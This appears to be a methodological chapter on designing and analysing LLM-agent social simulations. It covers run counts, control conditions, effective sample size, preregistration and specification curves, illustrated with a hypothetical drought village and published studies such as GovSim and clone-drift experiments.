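In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated AI companies, regulators, funders and customers to study the gap between a model's benchmark scores and its users' satisfaction. The researchers set what the benchmarks reward and what customers need, and the two differ. They are unusually open in saying that this structure partly defines outcomes such as the gap, and they use the experiments to see what interaction adds. They also run the whole simulation with actors that follow simple written rules, which helps separate the effects of the structure from those of the language models.

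The village team could do the same at almost no cost, because villagers who follow a fixed rule don't need a language model. In their review, Taillandier and colleagues say any study that explains a social mechanism should show that its agents explain more than minimal rules would. They also warn of "physics washing", where a carefully built environment lends credibility to agents whose behavior nobody has validated. Realistic rainfall and correct walking distances make the village look scientific, but they don't make Ines behave as a real baker would in a drought.

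### The echo-chamber experiment

Ye and colleagues tested several such settings in a simulated social network with 100 agents and 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed opinion about regulating advanced AI, on a five-point scale from strongly opposed to strongly in favor. In each round, the program activated some agents at random and showed them recent posts from their neighbors. An active agent could post, repost, reply or do nothing. Agents could not change their opinions or drop a neighbor, so the experiment can show who responds to whom but not whether anyone becomes more extreme.

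The researchers used two measures. *H* is the share of all replies and reposts that go to someone with the same opinion. The other, stance assortativity, corrects this for chance:

*r* = (*H* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*E* is the share of all responses that would go to someone with the same opinion by chance, given how many responses each opinion group sends and receives. If 50% of responses are same-opinion and chance would produce 30%, *r* is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29.

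They ran each condition 30 times with each of four models, changing one setting at a time. The table shows the change in each measure, with *H* in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Change | Measure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being active, from 0.3 to 0.5 | *r* | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
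| | *H* | +3.2 | +6.0 | +6.1 | +7.0 |
| Memory window, from 2 to 4 rounds | *r* | −0.009* | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| | *H* | −1.1* | +3.9 | +3.8 | +5.8 |
| Posts in the feed, from up to 5 to up to 10 | *r* | +0.001* | +0.010* | +0.015 | +0.008* |
| | *H* | +0.6* | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.6* |

A programmer could easily set the chance of being active without much thought, yet changing it moved both measures in all four models. The change raises the expected number of decisions in a run from 450 to 750. That increase alone doesn't explain the result, because both measures are shares and needn't grow with activity. More activity also gives an agent more posts to choose from, which may make it easier to find a like-minded one, but Ye and colleagues didn't test this.

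A longer memory made agents keep more to their own side in three models and had no clear effect in GPT-5.2.

Feed size mattered least, which is surprising because arguments about echo chambers often blame the feed. Agents had eight neighbors on average, but most had fewer because a few hubs had many, and only 30% to 50% of agents were active in a round, so there may often have been no sixth post for the limit to exclude. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about feeds on a busy platform. A team that tests a limit should first count how often it applies.

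The largest effect came from the format of the persona, which ought to be irrelevant. Ye and colleagues gave each agent's persona either as a bulleted list or as prose with the same facts. In GPT-5.2, prose lowered *r* by 0.194, nearly three times the effect of the activity setting in that model. The paired runs agreed on the type of action 99.7% of the time, so counting only posts, replies and reposts would have shown no difference. They agreed on whom to respond to 55.1% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two runs with the same persona agree, and it counts two ordinary posts as a disagreement, but the drop in *r* doesn't depend on it. In the other three models, *r* changed by at most 0.035.

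In separate runs, Ye and colleagues rewired the network so that agents with similar opinions were more or less likely to be neighbors, and changed which opinion group held the best-connected positions. Both changes affected who interacted with whom. This is expected, since agents who reply to their neighbors at random will mostly reply to like-minded agents if the researcher has given them mostly like-minded neighbors. Researchers who claim that their agents formed an echo chamber therefore have to show that the agents interacted with like-minded agents more than they would have by replying at random on the same network.

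### GovSim and the arithmetic of survival

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) presented GovSim, a simulation of shared resources that shows how closely a group's survival can depend on the rules. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, then discuss what happened. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the fishery collapses if fewer than five tons are left. A group survives if it lasts twelve months.

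Under these rules, five agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If each takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons are left after the first month, which grow to 80. After the second month, 20 are left, which grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third. But if the fish triple each month instead of doubling, the 40 tons left after the first month grow back to the limit of 100, and the agents can keep taking 12 tons each indefinitely. The number of agents matters too. If the fish double but ten agents take 10 tons each, the lake is empty after one month. Each agent behaves the same way in both versions of each comparison, but a reader who saw only the survival rate would call one group cooperative and the other greedy.

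Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested failed, and even the best survived in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents overfished more when they couldn't talk to each other. Those models are long out of date, so the numbers are of historical interest, but the two changes that affected survival are still instructive.

The discussion is an environment rule that favors cooperation because it gives agents a regular occasion to agree on a limit. Stored memories can then reinforce the agreement. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, where agents also share a lake and talk at the end of each month, one agent has a stored memory that the group unanimously supports a quota of 5 tons per person. When the program retrieves such a memory, it reminds the agent of the agreement before the next decision, whereas real fishing communities have to arrange their own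 reminders.

For the other change, Piatti and colleagues told agents that if everyone fished more than a certain amount, there would be fewer fish next month. This sentence was based on universalization, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Groups given the sentence survived significantly longer. Piatti and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of moral reasoning, and many of their models did have trouble predicting the long-term effects of their own catch. But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable amount, so they didn't have to calculate it. An agent that cared only about its own future catch could use it just as well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give one group the number without the moral framing and another the moral question without the number.

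### Which settings belong to the question

A result that changes with a setting is not always a weak result. Ye and colleagues call a setting context-relevant if it has a meaningful counterpart in human life or in social theory. If the outcome depends on such a setting, the study has learned something about when its claim holds. If it depends on a setting with no such counterpart, the study has learned something about its own software. For the village, the sorting might look like this:

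| Setting | Counterpart in a real village | What it means if the result changes |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the well refills | Rainfall and soil | Rationing appears only in some droughts |
| Number of households | Size of the village | The claim holds only for villages of some sizes |
| Whether neighbors see each other's buckets | Whether the well is in the open | Shame may be part of the explanation |
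| History shown as a table or as sentences | None | The result depends on the software |
| Default for unreadable answers | None | The result depends on the software |
| Memory weights, decay and window | Human memory, loosely | Unclear without data on people |

The team should write this table before the main runs, because afterward it is tempting to interpret every setting that made the result disappear as an interesting social condition.

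Memory settings are difficult to judge because they only partly correspond to human memory. People forget, and they remember insults better than errands, but their forgetting doesn't follow a fixed decay factor of 0.995 per hour, and a memory limited to "the last two rounds" matches nothing in a person's life. Someone could defend almost any value as realistic. Unless a team has taken its values from data on people, it should treat them as software choices and show that the conclusion holds under other reasonable values.

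If the program logs every memory's score at each decision, the team can do some of this checking without calling the model again, by recalculating the rankings with other weights. If doubling the weight on importance would have changed the retrieved memories in 2% of the prompts about water, the weight is unlikely to explain the result, although a few changed prompts could matter if they came early or before Ines's speech. If it would have changed 40%, the team needs new runs, because the old log doesn't show what would have happened after the first changed prompt.

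Only the two ratios between the three weights matter, because multiplying all three by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Those ratios, the decay, the reflection threshold and the room in the prompt make five memory settings. Testing every combination of three values for each would take 243 configurations. Changing one setting at a time from the baseline takes only 11, but it can miss effects that depend on a combination of settings. In Hishiki and colleagues' experiment, adding a single past encounter to the prompt cut cooperation by 64 percentage points when the agents had personalities and by 13 when they didn't. A team that had tested memory only on agents without personalities would have missed the larger effect.

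## Deciding how many runs to make and what to compare them with

In the imaginary village, fourteen of the twenty villagers mentioned the two-bucket rule. For twenty independent people, a standard 95% confidence interval around that share would run from about 46% to 88%. This interval is meaningless for the villagers because most of the fourteen heard about the rule from the same speech. If Ines had stayed at home on day six, perhaps none of them would have mentioned it.

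The unit of analysis is one independent observation. When agents affect one another, that unit is usually the run. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, uses the example of a network simulation that tracks a million packets of data. If all the packets come from one run, the experimenter has only one independent observation. Counting the packets separately is called pseudoreplication. The guide recommends reducing each run to one number and calculating the statistics from those numbers.

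### How much a crowd of agents is worth

Suppose *n* agents have outcomes with the same variance σ², and any two agents in a run have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then (σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). Independent agents would give σ² / *n*, so the group is worth only this many independent agents:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish published this correction in 1965 for clustered samples, such as households on the same street. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies it to teams of agents, whose answers become more alike as the agents talk.

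| Correlation ρ | 25 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 11.4 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The limit is 1/ρ, so a bigger population doesn't solve the problem. A team with one run can't estimate ρ, because that requires knowing how much runs differ.

Copies of a model can also share errors without interacting. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times each, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the figure only from 1.116 to 1.123. If a study uses the model to stand in for people, more copies or more runs won't remove these shared errors.

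Extra runs reduce uncertainty only about what the team samples anew each time. If every run uses the same twenty villagers, the results describe only those twenty characters. To support a claim about villages in general, the team needs new personas in each run.

### What a few runs can show

Suppose the village agrees on rationing in its only run. We then know that rationing can happen, but very little about how often. If it happened in just 2.5% of runs, a single run would still have a 2.5% chance of showing it, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from 2.5% to 100%.

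It is also hard to show that something doesn't happen. If nobody steals water in ten runs, theft could still occur in about 26% of runs, because at that rate ten runs would all be free of theft about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). For *n* runs without the event, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which gives 63% for three runs, 45% for five and 9.5% for thirty. It takes 59 runs to bring the bound below 5%.

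Averages from a few runs are also imprecise. Choi and colleagues' three reruns of the Smallville party drew 7.3 guests on average, with a 95% interval from about 4.5 to 10.2. A fourth run could plausibly have drawn from two to thirteen guests. The original run's five guests fall within that range, so the higher average in the reruns is no evidence that the newer model made the agents more sociable.

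Comparing two conditions requires enough runs in each, because the number of runs limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. The test calculates how often randomly relabeling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per condition, there are 20 ways to assign the six runs to the two conditions. Even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, the actual assignment and the one with the labels swapped make up 2 of the 20, so the two-sided p-value can't go below 0.10. The minimum is 0.03 with four runs per condition and 0.008 with five.

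In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated world ten times. Its fifty agents had no assigned goal and could write to each other on three simulated social platforms. Of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behavior, 32 met the researchers' criterion for stability across the ten runs. For those 32, a single run would usually have given a representative result.

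Other results were less dependable. In the main model, pairs whose first exchange expressed similar and unusually strong emotions were 1.24 times as likely as the average pair to become regular correspondents. One world with a different model, Llama 4 Scout, gave a larger figure of 1.39, but over ten Llama worlds the figure was 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Alisch and colleagues also write that the effect carries over to a third model, GLM-4.5-Air. That claim deserves little weight because they ran only one world with GLM, and the single Llama world had given a misleading result.

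A team can estimate in advance how many runs it needs. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the outcome between runs and *d* the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% level, each condition needs roughly

16 × (*s* / *d*)² runs.

If the number of households that keep to the limit typically varies by three between runs (*s* = 3), detecting a difference of four households takes nine runs per condition, and detecting a difference of two takes 36. Researchers must estimate *s* from pilot runs, and three or four are too few to do so reliably.

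Published studies vary widely in how many runs they make. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) lists the number for every experiment, with ten per condition for the main comparison of models and five for robustness tests. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares 30 runs of a simulated forum with 30 separate 30-day periods from a real one, Voat. Readers can therefore judge the simulation against the real forum's own variation, which a single month of data would not show.

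*SocioVerse2* (2026) states that it used three runs per language model on its standard tasks but only one for each forecast of an economic index, because a forecast run covers several years and repeating it would cost too much. It compares the forecasts with those of other methods, but readers can't tell from one run whether a second would have ranked in the same place.

### Eight copies and thirty rounds of talk

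Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how conversation affects copies of a model. Each run had eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same instructions and settings. In most conditions, each copy also had a private brief about a budget. In the Greenfield scenario, the agents were a committee dividing a $10 million community grant. Half read data that favored education, and the other half read data about wellbeing and green space. In the Riverton scenario, the agents divided $5 million to prepare a company for AI.

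In the main condition, the agents talked for 30 rounds. Each round had four conversations of six turns, always between agents with the same brief. Before and after, every agent filled in a ten-question personality inventory that had nothing to do with budgets. It gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of five traits. An agent's drift is the total change across the traits, ignoring direction:

drift = Σ |score after − score before|

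The researchers averaged the drift of the eight agents and used that one number for the run.

| What the agents had and did | Runs per scenario | Average drift, Greenfield | Average drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different briefs, talked within their half | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Different briefs, wrote alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Different briefs, did nothing | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| No briefs, talked within their half | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
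| No briefs, did nothing | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

In seven more runs per scenario, all eight agents had the same brief and could talk to anyone. The researchers use these runs only for description, because both the briefs and the network differ from those in the main condition.

Agents that talked drifted more than agents with the same briefs that did nothing. The difference was 0.917 in Greenfield (exact p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (p = 0.0039), or about 0.18 points per trait. Thirteen runs can be divided into groups of eight and five in 1,287 ways, so 0.0008 is the smallest p-value possible with this design.

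In the solo runs, each agent wrote private thoughts about the budget, with the same number of calls to the model but no partner. This produced about three-quarters of the extra drift. The remaining difference between talking and writing alone was 0.230 in Greenfield (p = 0.143) and 0.200 in Riverton (p = 0.392). Writing at length about a budget clearly changes how these agents answer a personality test, but the experiment doesn't show that having a partner adds to this change.

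It doesn't show that partners are irrelevant either. If the true differences are as large as the estimates, detecting them reliably would take about 18 runs per condition in Greenfield and more than 50 in Riverton, by a rough calculation from the run averages printed in the paper.

### Did the copies drift apart?

The drift score measures how far an agent's answers have moved from its earlier ones. If all eight copies became more neurotic by the same amount, their drift would be high, but they would be as alike as before. Something like this may have happened in Greenfield, where average extraversion and neuroticism rose in all eight runs relative to the agents that did nothing. The personality result is therefore evidence that the copies changed, but not that they diverged.

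The budgets are better evidence of separation. The gap between the two halves was wider among agents that talked than among agents that only read their briefs on four of five budget items in Greenfield and three of five in Riverton. But each half had its own brief and talked only among itself, so the wider gaps show the two halves moving apart and provide little evidence about individuals.

The paper's title refers to independence, which in statistics concerns the correlation between agents in the same run. Zheng, Luo and Luu measured this correlation for the drift scores and found −0.079 and 0.034 in the runs where agents talked, and 0.129 and 0.043 in the runs where agents had briefs and did nothing. The agents that did nothing had no contact with each other, so their higher values are probably noise. Talking did not noticeably increase the correlation in drift scores between agents in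 the same run.

A low correlation on one questionnaire doesn't make it safe to count agents separately. Agents in the same run share a history, which is the reason to use the run as the unit. Estimates from five to eight runs are also rough, and a rule about water that spreads through a village will produce far more correlation than answers to a personality test.

One of the paper's side experiments shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. Zheng, Luo and Luu switched off the part of the program that turns conversations into structured memories and compared three runs with talk to three without talk or briefs. In Greenfield, drift was 1.71 higher with talk. Treating the agents as independent gives p = 0.00000006, while treating the runs as independent gives p = 0.10. They use the second figure and call the result exploratory.

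Some of the drift is also ordinary inconsistency, since agents with no brief and nothing to do still drifted by about one point. The inventory used a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds randomness to a model's answers. When the researchers asked the questions again at temperature zero, agents that had done nothing drifted by zero because their prompt hadn't changed. Agents that had talked still drifted by 1.23 in Greenfield and 1.09 in Riverton, so random answering can't fully explain the drift. The researchers didn't repeat the check for agents that wrote alone, so we can't tell whether the drift at temperature zero came from conversation or would follow from any long text in the prompt.

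The researchers chose the personality inventory as their primary outcome without registering that choice externally. Two other measures, conformity and consistency of wording, changed in Riverton but not in Greenfield, so readers can't rule out that the inventory became the main outcome because it changed in both scenarios. The researchers did fix the design of the solo runs before looking at their results.

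Later tests on other models, with eight runs against five, offer some reassurance about the basic comparison between talking and doing nothing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini drifted significantly more with talking in both scenarios, and Llama-4-Scout did so in Riverton. GPT-4.1-mini barely changed, and GLM-4.7-Flash answered too inconsistently for its results to be conclusive.

### Ten identical agents and five personality types

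Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) made a bolder claim about personality in an earlier study, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*. They placed ten agents on a 50-by-50 grid. All ran on Llama 2, a 2023 model, and started with no personality or memories. At each of 100 steps, each agent sent a message to any others within five squares, rewrote its memory and chose where to move.

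Takata and colleagues gave the agents a 93-question version of the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 four-letter types. At the start, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ. By the end, the agents were spread across five types, with four agents typed as ISTJ and three as ENTJ. The researchers conclude that individuality can emerge through interaction and suggest that the agents may have taken on leader-like and follower-like roles.

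The table of types appears to come from one run. The types also exaggerate small differences, because the agents started near 50% on three of the four scales, where a few changed answers could flip a letter. The INTJ agent differed from the others before it had exchanged any messages, when only its name and position on the grid set it apart. If those differences are enough to change an agent's type, then 100 steps of accumulated memory could also change it without any social process.

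The study did include a suitable control. The researchers varied how far messages could travel, with ten runs for each distance, and the control was distance zero, where no agent heard from any other. ENTJ was the most common type at every distance, including zero. Agents therefore moved away from INFJ even when nobody spoke to them, so interaction can't be the whole explanation.

The agents did show a greater variety of types when messages could get through, which is the best evidence for the researchers' claim. But the researchers present the types in pie charts with no statistical test, and they don't show how much the variety differed between runs. They made ten runs per distance, so they could have counted the types in each run and compared the counts.

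### What to compare the runs with

Repeating a simulation shows how stable its result is, but a stable result can still have a dull explanation. For the village, these comparisons would each test a different one:

| Comparison | What the team changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Villagers never see each other's words or actions | The model favors two buckets anyway |
| Solo generation | Villagers write private thoughts as often as they would have talked | Longer reflection leads to the rule |
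| Shuffled partners | Each message goes to a random villager | Any talk about water would do |
| Rule-based agents | Villagers follow a fixed rule for drawing water | The well's refill rate produces the pattern |
| One component removed | The whole village runs again without, say, reflections | The result doesn't need that component |

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, used a control without interaction. Groups of twelve agents wrote posts about technology policy for six rounds. In one condition they saw only the topic, and in another they also saw five posts by other agents, ranked by likes. The researchers ran every condition with the same combinations of model, topic and random seed. The agents wrote thousands of posts, but the researchers used the 64 combinations in their main panel as the unit of analysis. Seeing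 the ranked posts made the final posts slightly more alike in wording, by 0.0082 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.0043 to 0.0121). The researchers point out that this comparison can't separate the effect of seeing posts from the effect of ranking them. Separating the two would take a third condition with unranked posts.

They also tested whether four hostile accounts persuade agents better than one. Four accounts would normally post more, so from the second round on, the researchers showed every agent exactly one hostile post per round in both conditions. With exposure equal, four accounts had no reliable advantage. If the four accounts had posted freely, the researchers could easily have mistaken the effect of more posts for an effect of coordination.

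Studies of interaction most often need a comparison with a model generating text alone. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk without a topic for up to 1,000 rounds and found that new words kept appearing while the range of meaning stayed narrow. They then ran a single model that read only its own earlier output. Its output also drifted from its starting point and then slowed in much the same way, so conversation may not be necessary for the pattern. Without that run, readers could easily have attributed the pattern to the agents' influence on one another.

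Another approach is to estimate the two influences statistically. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for agents that discuss their opinions, separating the influence of the other agents from the language model's own bias. This can get more information out of existing runs, but unlike a control run, which removes the other agents, it relies on the statistical model being right.

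A team can sometimes create a comparison after the runs are finished by shuffling partners in the records. Alisch and colleagues noticed that some of the same pairs became regular correspondents in several of their ten worlds. Sociable agents would often pair up by chance, so the researchers randomly rewired each world's network 400 times, keeping every agent's number of regular partners the same. Pairs that recurred in at least four worlds were 1.9 times as common in the original networks as in the rewired ones. The excess disappeared when the researchers used only five of the worlds. It was also absent in ten Llama 4 Scout worlds, where 11 pairs recurred in three or more worlds, compared with an expected 21.4. Ten runs were therefore enough to find the effect in one configuration and to show that it didn't carry over to another.

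Rewiring the records takes almost no work, but it can't show how agents would have behaved with other partners. To find that out, the village team would have to deliver the messages to random villagers while the simulation is running.

Rule-based agents can also show how good a score is possible. *SocioVerse2* measures how closely language-model agents reproduce a classic rule-based simulation. It scored that simulation against itself over ten runs and got 0.911, because the runs differ by chance. A language model that scores 0.90 is therefore close to the practical maximum.

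Controls need enough runs too. With ten runs of the village and only one run without interaction, the team could not tell how much the control varies. When several controls share one main condition, a good rule is to multiply the number of runs per control by the square root of the number of controls to get the number of runs for the main condition. With four controls, that could mean sixteen runs of the village and eight of each control. If the outcome varies by three households between runs, this would usually detect a difference of about four households, or somewhat more after a correction for making four comparisons.

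### Removing one component and rerunning everything

An ablation can show that a group outcome depends on a component only if the group interacts without it. Park and colleagues' interview ablation did not meet this condition.

Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of intervention, including removing memory, adding more agents and mixing models from different companies, and reran the whole simulation for each one. Most versions ran for 200 rounds, with three runs per model. No intervention reliably widened the range of meaning within a run. Training a model to give more varied answers did significantly increase the differences between runs. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the differences had grown because the agents had fallen into repetitive, often nonsensical sequences that varied from run to run.

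With three runs per model, finding no significant effect is weak evidence that an intervention does nothing. The comparison between runs provides especially weak evidence, because three runs make only three pairs and each run is in two of them. Still, the results make it unlikely that any of the thirteen interventions produces a large, consistent improvement.

Removing a component often changes something else, such as the length of the prompt. Swapping the component between agents avoids some of this. Alisch and colleagues exchanged memories or personas between ordinary agents and one agent with an authoritarian persona, then gave the altered copies personality tests outside the simulation. Across twenty pairs, either exchange moved the recipient's scores about 60% of the way toward the donor's.

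The researchers also swapped two agents' memories and conversation histories, then restarted the world. One was the authoritarian agent, which had stopped acting by then. The other was an ordinary agent that took 49 actions when it continued with its own history but none with the authoritarian agent's history, although its persona was unchanged. This shows that history can override a persona, but the result comes from a single continuation. All twenty exchanges in the tests used the same authoritarian agent, so an agent with a less extreme persona might give different results.

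### Testing whether a group coordinates

The comparisons so far are used to find what caused an outcome. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, instead asks whether a group of agents coordinates at all. In the main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Agents don't see each other's choices and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

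Ten identical agents can reach a target of 100 by all choosing 10. They can't reach 104, because they all choose the same number and their total is always a multiple of ten. Six choosing 10 and four choosing 11 would work, but the agents have no way to discuss who does which.

One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

*V* is the error in the group's total, and *X*ₖ is how far agent *k* is from an equal share of the target. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive *S* means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of the information from each member's contribution taken separately.

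Short records make mutual information look larger than it is, so a positive score alone proves little. Riedl compares the scores with several baselines. Shuffling choices among agents within a round destroys any stable roles. Shuffling short blocks of rounds disrupts the way agents adjust to each other over time. Another baseline uses rule-based agents that all search for the target by repeatedly halving the range, without coordinating.

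Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts: a plain prompt, one with personas, and one with personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. The share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between prompts. Only about 3.5% of individual groups reached p < 0.05 on *S*, no more than expected by chance, yet all 600 groups together gave overwhelming evidence of a positive score. A test like this can therefore detect an effect across a large collection of runs without being able to tell whether it is present in a single simulated village.

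The choice of baseline also matters. Another of Riedl's measures asks how well two agents' current choices jointly predict their next ones, beyond what either predicts alone. In one robustness check, which sorted the choices into three levels, two baselines gave opposite answers:

| Prompt | p-value after removing a steady trend over time | p-value after removing what rule-based agents would do |
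|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Riedl trusts the rule-based baseline more and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. This preference is reasonable because agents that merely follow the feedback can look coordinated, and the rule-based agents account for this. But a p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing three prompts. A team could have chosen which prompts to credit with coordination by trying both baselines and reporting only one.

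All three prompts tell agents to start from the midpoint of the range, which pushes them toward identical choices. The third also tells them to adapt their choices to complement the group. This last instruction suits Riedl's main claim, that prompts can steer a group toward coordination, but it would be leading in a study of spontaneous coordination.

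## Fixing measures and analysis before the main runs

After its pilot runs, the village team knows roughly what its agents do but still has many choices to make. It could count promises or buckets, drop a run in which the model refused to write a quarrel, or add three runs if the result is close. With preregistration, the team makes these choices before the main runs start. It writes down its hypotheses, measures and analysis, and posts the dated document on a public site such as OSF Registries.

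### What to write down

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments with AI agents. The table below fills in its main fields for the village and adds a few needed for a simulated world. The team wants to know whether villagers take less water when their neighbors can see how much they draw.

| What to record | Entry for the village |
|---|---|
| Claim | More households keep to two buckets a day when neighbors can see each other's draws |
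| Primary measure | Households that draw two buckets or fewer on day ten, counted from the program's log |
| Configuration | Exact model version and settings, every prompt word for word, memory settings, environment rules, starting intentions |
| Number of runs | 16 with visible draws and 16 with hidden draws, each with new personas |
| Analysis | Difference between the two averages, with a 95% interval; the claim holds if the whole interval is above two households |
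| Exclusions | Drop a run only if the program crashes; if an answer is unreadable after one retry, repeat that household's last draw |
| Stopping rule | Every run lasts ten days; no analysis until all 32 runs are finished |
| Model used as judge | None for the primary measure; for a secondary measure of hostility, the judge's version, its full prompt and a rule for disagreements |
| Pilot history | Two models and twelve prompt wordings tried, one short run per wording |

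Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro also recommends recording the date of access and keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs. In the template, researchers are asked to confirm that they haven't started collecting data. They can plan a study in stages, as long as the document includes the rule for moving from one stage to the next. For example, the team could write that if the well never falls below half full in the first four runs, they will halve the refill rate and start again.

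The pilot history is the least familiar entry. Vaccaro doesn't treat trying many prompts as misconduct, but readers need to know about it. Suppose all twelve wordings have the same effect on compliance, and the number of compliant households varies between runs with a standard deviation of three. The best of the twelve trial runs will be about five households above the average by luck alone. New runs remove that luck, which is why pilot runs must not count toward the result. But if the wordings do differ in their effect, new runs with the chosen wording will keep producing flattering results. Preregistering the chosen wording doesn't solve this, so the team should also run some of the wordings it rejected.

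A model used as a judge needs a fixed prompt because small changes to the prompt can shift its answers a lot. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) reports that ChatGPT labeled about 19% of a set of texts as neutral in tone, but over 54% when the prompt also asked for an explanation. Asking for an explanation looks like good practice, so a team could easily add the request halfway through a study without expecting it to change the results.

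Exclusions deserve the same care, because failures are common. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) compared many methods of classifying text, using preregistered decisions. One model failed completely in 36 cases, and several others gave no usable answer for some inputs even after retries. In a simulated village, missing answers are unlikely to be random. If the model refuses to write threats, dropping incomplete runs removes the villages with the worst quarrels, so the results understate conflict.

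The stopping rule prevents the team from ending the runs as soon as it likes the result. If two conditions don't differ and a team tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs, it will find a "significant" difference about 14% of the time.

### How to read a specification curve

A specification curve can show whether other reasonable configurations of a study would have given the same answer, which preregistering a single configuration can't do. It plots the results from many defensible versions of the study, sorted from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each result.

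Suppose another team asks whether more villagers keep to the limit when they can talk to each other. The team uses two models, two memory lengths and two measures, which makes eight versions. The effect is the number of compliant households with conversation minus the number without it.

| Effect of talking | Model | Memory | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | B | Short | Buckets drawn |
| −1 | B | Long | Buckets drawn |
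| 0 | A | Short | Buckets drawn |
| +1 | A | Long | Buckets drawn |
| +4 | B | Short | Says it follows the rule |
| +5 | B | Long | Says it follows the rule |
| +7 | A | Short | Says it follows the rule |
| +8 | A | Long | Says it follows the rule |

A published curve would show each effect as a dot with its confidence interval. The effects range from −2 to +8, mostly because of the choice of measure (last column). Changing the measure moves the effect by 6.5 households on average, compared with 2.5 for the model and 1 for the memory. Talking makes these villagers say that they follow the rule but has little effect on how much water they take.

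A team that reported only the last four rows could truthfully write that the effect appeared in both models and with both memory lengths. Vaccaro calls this an illusion of robustness. The checks are real, but they all come from rows where the effect is positive.

Real curves seldom split this cleanly on a single choice. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analyzed survey data on immigration and attitudes to welfare and produced 4,392 estimates of the same relationship. The sign of the estimates depended on combinations of choices, and no single choice separated the positive ones from the negative ones.

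### What three large comparisons found

Three studies have mapped such choices for language models that stand in for people in experiments or surveys. All three tested models answering alone, so they provide no direct evidence about interacting groups.

The results of Vaccaro's anchoring experiment ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse across 2,430 versions. Not all of that spread comes from arbitrary choices. Some of it reflects differences among the five estimation questions, and people's anchoring also varies by question.

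In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) compared 252 configurations for simulating 85 real people who had completed two psychological scales, one measuring belief in a just world and the other feelings toward two ethnic groups. The configurations differed in model, randomness or reasoning effort, demographic detail, and whether the model saw the questions together or separately.

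The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 in the human data and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulated samples. The closest configuration, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00. Researchers could not have justified choosing 1 over 0.5 in advance with much confidence.

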